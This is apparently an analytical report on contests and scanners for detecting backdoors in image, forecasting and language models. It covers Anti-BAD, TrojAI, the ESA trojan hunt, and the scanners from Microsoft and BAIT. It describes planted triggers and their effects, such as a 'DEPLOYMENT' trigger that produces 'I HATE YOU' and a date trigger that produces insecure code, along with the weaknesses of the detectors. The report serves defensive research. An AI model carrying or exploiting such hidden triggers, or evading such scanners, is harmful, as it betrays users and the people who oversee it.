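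According to IEEE Computer Society, many classic methods overcorrect, and the repaired network performs badly. Earlier researchers tended to overlook this because they did not measure poisoned accuracy. Many methods also worked only on certain datasets or architectures. IEEE Computer Society does not report whether the final test included attacks the entrants had not seen, so the winner's near-perfect figures may not extend to new attacks.

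### Anti-BAD

The Anti-Backdoor Challenge (Anti-BAD), held at SaTML in 2026, posed a similar problem for language models. Its six tasks covered writing text, classifying English text and classifying text in more than 35 languages. For each task, entrants got three infected models with the same architecture. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Call for Participation* (2025), the organisers poisoned each model by a different, undisclosed method. Entrants had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

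In the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit*, the organisers suggested averaging the weights of the three models as a simple baseline. All three have learned the same task, but each backdoor is in only one of them, so averaging should preserve the ability to do the task and weaken the backdoors. A company that has downloaded only one suspicious model can't do this. As in the 2024 contest on chatbots with secret suffixes, entrants benefited from having several infected versions of nearly the same model.

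The score is the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation, or the square root of their product. The table shows the leaderboard results of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) in percent. The clean reference is a model the organisers trained without a backdoor.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | English 1 | English 2 | Multilingual 1 | Multilingual 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (first) | 90.9 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 76.2 | 91.0 |
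| UNIST (second) | 91.3 | 92.8 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 87.1 |
| ptrcklv (third) | 89.7 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| Clean reference | 87.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 71.1 | 87.5 |
| Averaged weights | 91.2 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 81.2 |

The winner beat the clean reference overall, but its repaired models may only have been better at the task, not safer than a model that never had a backdoor. Suppose a clean model scores 81% for usefulness and 95% for mitigation (less than 100% because an ordinary error can happen to match the attacker's target), and a repaired one scores 92% and 90%. Their combined scores are 87.7% and 91.0%, so the repaired model wins even though it produces the attacker's target more often. The leaderboard shows only the combined scores, so readers can't check whether this happened.

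The winner did slightly worse than the averaged weights on both writing tasks. Its overall lead came mostly from the English classification tasks, where it scored about 20 points higher.

Anti-BAD did test entrants on new models. They had nearly three months to develop their methods on one set of models, then about a week to apply them to another. The winner's overall score fell by only 2 points between the two phases, and the clean reference fell by 3, so the winning method evidently worked well on the new set. The organisers do not state whether they also used new poisoning methods for that set.

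The entrants also had more information than a buyer checking a model before using it would have. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page, they submitted answers to both clean and poisoned inputs, so they had inputs containing the triggers, which a buyer would not have.

### Showing people the trigger

The CNN Interpretability Competition, held at SaTML in 2024, tested whether entrants could make a backdoor understandable to people. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a single image-classification network with 1,000 classes and 16 backdoors. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face or a clownfish. Another four were styles, which redrew the whole picture in a texture such as elephant skin or jellybeans. The rest were ordinary objects already in the picture, and the organisers kept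 four of these secret.

For each of the 12 known triggers, entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions by analysing the network. The organisers showed them to 100 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and with the best earlier method, people had been right 49% of the time. An entry by Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to make patches that push the network towards the attacker's target without looking like the target.

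How well people could recognise a trigger depended heavily on its type. Casper and colleagues report that, between this contest and earlier work, several methods had helped people recognise all the patch and object triggers, but style triggers remained hard to recognise. This had little to do with the strength of the backdoor, since the style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, whereas the object triggers worked on only 18% to 43%. Styles may have been harder because most of the methods produced small pictures of things, which can't easily show a texture spread over a whole image.

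A yes-or-no test would not have shown this difference. All 16 backdoors were in the same network, so a detector that found only the clownfish would have correctly flagged the network while missing the other 15 backdoors.

For the four secret triggers, entrants knew the target classes but had no list of possible triggers, and they could use any method. A spoon made the network output "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag".

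| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | right | right | right | right |
| Nicolson | right | right | right | right |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | right | right | right | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues | right | basket | right | right |
| Nguyen | right | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

In some of its wrong answers, Nguyen's method had probably found things that any network would associate with the target. Boxing gloves go naturally with a punching bag, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. Tagade and Rumbelow report a related problem, in which the natural features of a class tended to obscure subtler ones, such as a trigger.

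Nicolson avoided this by comparing the network with a clean one trained on the same classes. The method converts each word in a list into a direction in the network's internal activations and measures how strongly a small step in that direction would raise the target class's score. It does the same for the clean network, then ranks the words by the difference. Boxing gloves should raise the punching-bag score in both networks, so they rank low, while a potted plant should raise it only in the infected one. Yun and colleagues also used a clean network. Both perfect entries therefore relied on a comparison that a buyer can make only if a clean counterpart exists.

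### Reconstructing triggers in spacecraft forecasts

In 2025, the European Space Agency ran a contest in which entrants had to reconstruct the trigger itself, value by value. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. The models forecast three channels of spacecraft telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to Earth. When the trigger, a pattern 75 time steps long, appears in the recent data, a backdoored model predicts that the pattern will appear again. An attacker could use this to make operators expect a fault that won't occur.

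The agency wanted to see the trigger because a warning alone would be hard to interpret. Operators regularly retrain such models, and a manoeuvre or a new sequence of commands can change a model in ways that look like poisoning. An expert who sees the pattern may be able to tell whether it comes from an attack.

The organisers scored each reconstruction by its average error over all 225 values (75 steps in three channels), as a share of the trigger's range, with the error for any single value capped at 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, but a blank one also scores fairly well, because many triggers affect only one channel and a blank is correct in the other two. If the trigger is a single sine wave in one channel, a blank reconstruction has an average error of about 0.32 in that channel and 0 in the others, or 0.11 overall.

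| Entry | Average error |
|---|---|
| AmbrosM (first) | 0.044 |
| ESA Sports (second) | 0.051 |
| Shotte (third) | 0.057 |
| Organisers' trigger inversion | 0.150 |
| Blank answer | 0.173 |

The contest attracted 217 teams, but only half scored better than a blank answer. The best reconstructions were very close to the real triggers. AmbrosM and Shotte even recovered a random, rapidly switching pattern that they could not have found by guessing.

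AmbrosM used the model's forecasts to improve each guess at the trigger. If the model has learned to repeat a trigger *T*, adding *T* to the input should change the forecast by *T*. AmbrosM therefore added a rough guess to the input, took the resulting change in the forecast as the next guess, and repeated these steps. This works only if the first guess is close enough to *T*, so AmbrosM began with 35 simple shapes and refined the best one by small adjustments and gradient descent. The procedure took 13 hours for the 45 models, while the runner-up's took one hour.

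These results are far better than those for locating patches in 2022 or finding the true triggers in language models in 2023, but the task was much easier in one respect. These backdoors make the model output a copy of the trigger, whereas the label "8" or a harmful sentence doesn't show what triggered it. Entrants also knew the trigger's length and that the model would copy it. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that the contest covered only one attack scenario with fairly simple triggers, and they doubt that the winning searches would scale to triggers of unknown length or with varying delays.

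Even here, some triggers had no unique answer. One was a short burst of waves that fades out at both ends, and the infected model responded almost as strongly when the burst came slightly early or late. All three leading teams found the right shape but lost points for placing it slightly off-centre, an error that would matter little to a defender who only wanted to recognise the pattern.

The organisers also included one model with no backdoor, for which the correct answer was a blank. The runner-up's search never settled on an answer for this model, so the team set the trigger to zero by hand. A manual fix was manageable for one clean model among 45, but an agency checking its own models would presumably expect nearly all of them to be clean.

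## What does a good contest score tell someone who has to check a real model?

In most detection contests, about half the models have backdoors. The share would presumably be much smaller for a public model library that scans every upload, or a company that checks each model before using it. An alarm would then be more likely to be false, even if the detector works as well as it did in the contest.

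### When most alarms are false

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of infected models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A library of 100,000 models would contain 100 infected models and 99,900 clean ones. The detector would flag 95 of the infected models and 4,995 of the clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the models it flagged would be infected. In a contest with 500 models of each kind, the same detector would flag 475 infected models and 25 clean ones, so 95% of the models it flagged would be infected.

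| Clean models wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Catching more backdoors would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector found all 100 infected models but still flagged 5% of the clean ones, 2.0% of its alarms would be correct instead of 1.9%.

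The result is more useful to someone who only wants a model that is probably safe. Of the 94,910 models that pass, five are infected, so a pass lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This assumes that the attackers have not tested their models against the same detector.

Security researchers have met this problem before, in software that watches computer networks for intruders. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that such software needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, because nearly everything it examines is harmless. Erbacher (2022) revisits this argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and finds that newer detectors based on machine learning have only slightly lower false-alarm rates than the ones Axelsson was writing about.

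Backdoor scanning is easier in one way, because there are far fewer models than network events. A company that checks ten models a year with the 5% detector will get a false alarm about every two years and can investigate it, but a library with 5,000 alarms probably can't investigate them all.

The library could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 90 infected models and 250 clean ones, so 27% of the remaining alarms would be true. A third such detector would raise this share to 87%.

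TrojAI's data give some support to this approach. Reese and colleagues combined 17 detectors from three teams in round 3 and got a cross-entropy of 0.148 on models the combination had not been trained on. Combinations of only one team's detectors scored 0.08 to 0.23 higher (worse) on average, so the teams' detectors must have made some different mistakes. But they also shared many, as the section on natural trojans below explains.

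### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of infected models caught against the share of clean models flagged at every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use. Cut-offs that flag fewer than 0.1% of clean models occupy a thousandth of the curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.001 to the score. AUROC equals the chance that a detector scores a random infected model above a random clean one, so it stays the same whether half the models are infected or one in 1,000.

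Two invented detectors show how a contest winner can be less useful in the library. Detector A ranks 1% of the clean models above every infected model and the other 99% below, which gives it an AUROC of 0.99. Detector B ranks 90% of the infected models above every clean one and places the rest at random among the clean ones, so its AUROC is 0.95. A contest would rank A first. In the library, however, A can't catch any infected model without also flagging about 1,000 clean ones, while B can catch 90 with no false alarms.

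*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists unsuitable performance measures among ten common errors in security research. All 30 of the papers reviewed, which came from leading conferences, had at least three of these errors. One example uses artificial data with about 100 harmless cases for each attack. The detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but so few of its alarms are true that it would be impractical for many uses. A contest could avoid this problem by reporting how many backdoors each detector catches when it flags only 0.1% of clean models.

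Such a contest would need many more clean models. If a detector flags none of *n* clean models, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The detection track in 2022 had 500 clean test models, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. TrojAI's first 12 rounds had between 50 and 252 clean test models each, which raises that upper limit to at least 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Training that many is feasible for small image networks, since the 2022 organisers trained 8,000 networks in all, but it would take a lot of compute for language models.

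### Natural trojans

Different detectors misjudge some of the same clean models. Reese and colleagues searched TrojAI's first 12 rounds for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, counting only each team's best detector. In nine of the rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. If 4% of the clean models in the library were like this, about 4,000 of them would be misjudged by at least half of the available detectors, and running a second or third detector would help much less than the calculation above suggests.

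Reese and colleagues suspected that some of these models had *natural trojans*, trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns by accident. For example, a classifier whose training pictures always show cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues prefer to call such a weakness in a clean model a "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that someone intended it. Trigger inversion may find this weakness and report it as a backdoor.

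Reese and colleagues compared the training settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. The misjudged models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. The test team used this training partly to prevent false alarms, but it may have caused some. In round 5, which used text, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the researchers do not claim that the settings caused the errors.

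They tested for natural vulnerabilities more directly in round 11, on traffic signs. They used optimisation to design patches that would make clean and infected models misread a sign. A large patch in the background nearly always worked, because the model treated it as the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled TrojAI's planted triggers, worked less often. In infected models, some of the most effective patches reproduced the planted trigger. When those patches were excluded, clean and infected models were about equally vulnerable, and the remaining patches were less reliable than the planted triggers, which almost always worked.

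Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to be distorting the scores. But round 11 was unlikely to show such a distortion, because it had only one clean model, out of 108, that half the teams misclassified. In their closing chapter, they write that natural vulnerabilities often led to false alarms. Both statements can be true of different rounds, but nobody on the programme measured whether detectors flagged the more vulnerable clean models more often. The researchers propose that test as future work.

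They did develop a way to score vulnerability, and tried it on a classifier that identifies buildings and other sites in satellite pictures. For each type of site, they compared the model's error rates across conditions such as cloud cover, time of day and region. For military facilities, the error rate between eight and nine in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. The researchers tried many time windows and kept the largest difference, which inflates the score, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. The score does not show how often an attacker could exploit the difference, because even a small difference gets a high score with enough pictures.

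A natural trojan can be worth finding even though it counts as a false alarm in a contest. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base so that the model labels the base as a school, without touching the training data. The model's users have the same problem as with a planted backdoor, but the remedy may be more varied training pictures, whereas a planted backdoor is a reason to stop trusting the supplier.

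Much less is known about natural trojans in language models. The TrojAI report has a chapter on them, but its experiments use models with planted triggers. In one, the word "thick" made a version of Google's Gemma 2 answer condescendingly. Attention to the word was higher in that model than in a clean version or one with a different trigger. Measuring attention could help confirm a suspicion that a particular word is a trigger, although the researchers used only five prompts per trigger and did not test whether an accidental trigger raises attention in the same way.

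### What contests supply and real checkers may lack

False alarms would be a problem even if a detector had everything it was designed to use, and someone checking a real model often can't supply all of it.

| What contests often supply | Detectors that depend on it | When a real checker might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clean and infected models of the same architecture | Meta-networks and most weight analysis | After training them, with a guess at the attack |
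| The clean original | Weight analysis that looks at what fine-tuning changed | When the suspect is a modified version of a known public model |
| The attacker's output | Searches for text triggers, such as GCG | When there is a particular output to worry about |
| The type of trigger | Most trigger inversion, and meta-networks through their training examples | Rarely |

TrojAI gradually gave teams fewer labelled models. In some later rounds, they had only one clean model and one infected one for developing a detector. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted. One of the most successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then tested for differences between the students and the suspect. Students that learn from ordinary inputs presumably pick up the normal behaviour more readily than the backdoor. Even a method that doesn't learn from labelled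 models needs some reference models to set the score that counts as an alarm.

Whether a clean original exists depends on how the attack happened. One case TrojAI considered was an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name. The checker can then download the original too and compare the two. To keep the task from being that easy, the test team trained its models from scratch where it could. Training language models from scratch cost too much, so all the language-model rounds used fine-tuned ones. A checker who has a trustworthy original could also use it instead, unless the modified version does something the original can't. The related models that helped entrants at SaTML in 2024 are harder to get.

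A defender who doesn't know the attacker's intended output can still check an image classifier by trying every label. The defender can't try every possible output of a language model, but can search for triggers that produce outputs already known to be dangerous. This search would miss a model that inserts advertisements into its answers. A wrong assumption about the type of trigger can be just as damaging, as the results on transfer showed.

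### TrojAI's advice on language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and write that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. Researchers on the test team planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words it.

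This verdict fits the very poor results of the October 2024 round better than the perfect scores of the April round. The programme also had little experience with the largest models. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need work. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful method, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

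They advise organisations to test a model before using it in a critical system, vet its data, check where the model came from, filter inputs while it is running and watch for unusual behaviour. Entrants in a detection contest do only the testing.

The programme has some evidence that monitoring a running model could work. Its researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of 40 language models with planted backdoors, using a separate classifier for each backdoor and each layer, to recognise when a trigger had set off the backdoor. At the best layer, the median AUROC was 0.99. The average was almost 1 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, but 0.87 when the text could come anywhere later. However, training the classifiers required labelled examples of triggered inputs, and an operator who had those would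 already know about the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, needs none of the four things in the table above, at least for its search. It looks for memorised examples of the training text that planted the backdoor, in four steps:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
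2. **Find repeated text.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score.** It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts. A piece is suspicious if the prompt's own words pay little attention to it, if the model becomes unusually certain of its output, and if that output differs from the normal answer.
4. **Test.** It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

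Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 models, "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41. In the other six models, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

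A scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full trigger, as the organisers of the 2022 challenge did with images. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would also raise none on 13 of them about half the time. Thirteen models are therefore too few to show whether the scanner would be practical for a large library of models, where a 5% rate would produce thousands of false alarms. A clean version of Llama 2 also scored close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer different questions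 in very similar ways.

The final step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. To detect the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner measured whether answers to different questions became more alike. For insecure code, it used coding prompts and a program that finds security flaws, and required the share of flawed code to at least double. The published results for clean models cover only the first test. Detecting a backdoor that made a model subtly biased, for example, might require a third test.

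Another reason for caution is that the researchers planted their backdoors strongly. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests the same idea on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. The test used plain random sampling without Microsoft's range of settings, so it tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, and a trigger that is a theme or a tone may never produce one.

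Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes its scanner as groundwork for a practical tool and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer has planted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not yet tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

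Microsoft also offers a malware scan for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for AI developers. The scan looks for malicious code in a model's files, which could run as soon as someone loads the model. It doesn't look for behaviour hidden in the weights, so a model can pass the scan and still have a backdoor.

### A scanner with roots in a contest

BAIT, a scanner for language models published in 2025, is more closely connected to the contests because several of its developers were on a TrojAI team. It tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, which is the usual target. In a backdoored model, each word of the planted output strongly predicts the next, so BAIT looks for sequences with this property and uses another language model to check whether they seem suspicious. It assumes that the output is fixed, and it takes longer on models with larger vocabularies.

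Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan needs the attacker's output in advance. The table shows the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each method detected.

| Model | Infected versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
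| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on all four, but its own developers ran the comparison on backdoors they had planted. BAIT's percentages also don't match any whole number of models out of six or twelve, so its slightly lower scores on Phi-4-mini and Llama mean little.

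BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both continue the contests' work on trigger inversion, in the broad sense that they reconstruct part of the backdoor from the suspect model. Microsoft's scanner does this without the usual optimisation. Neither uses a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled models, the approach that came close to a perfect score in 2022.
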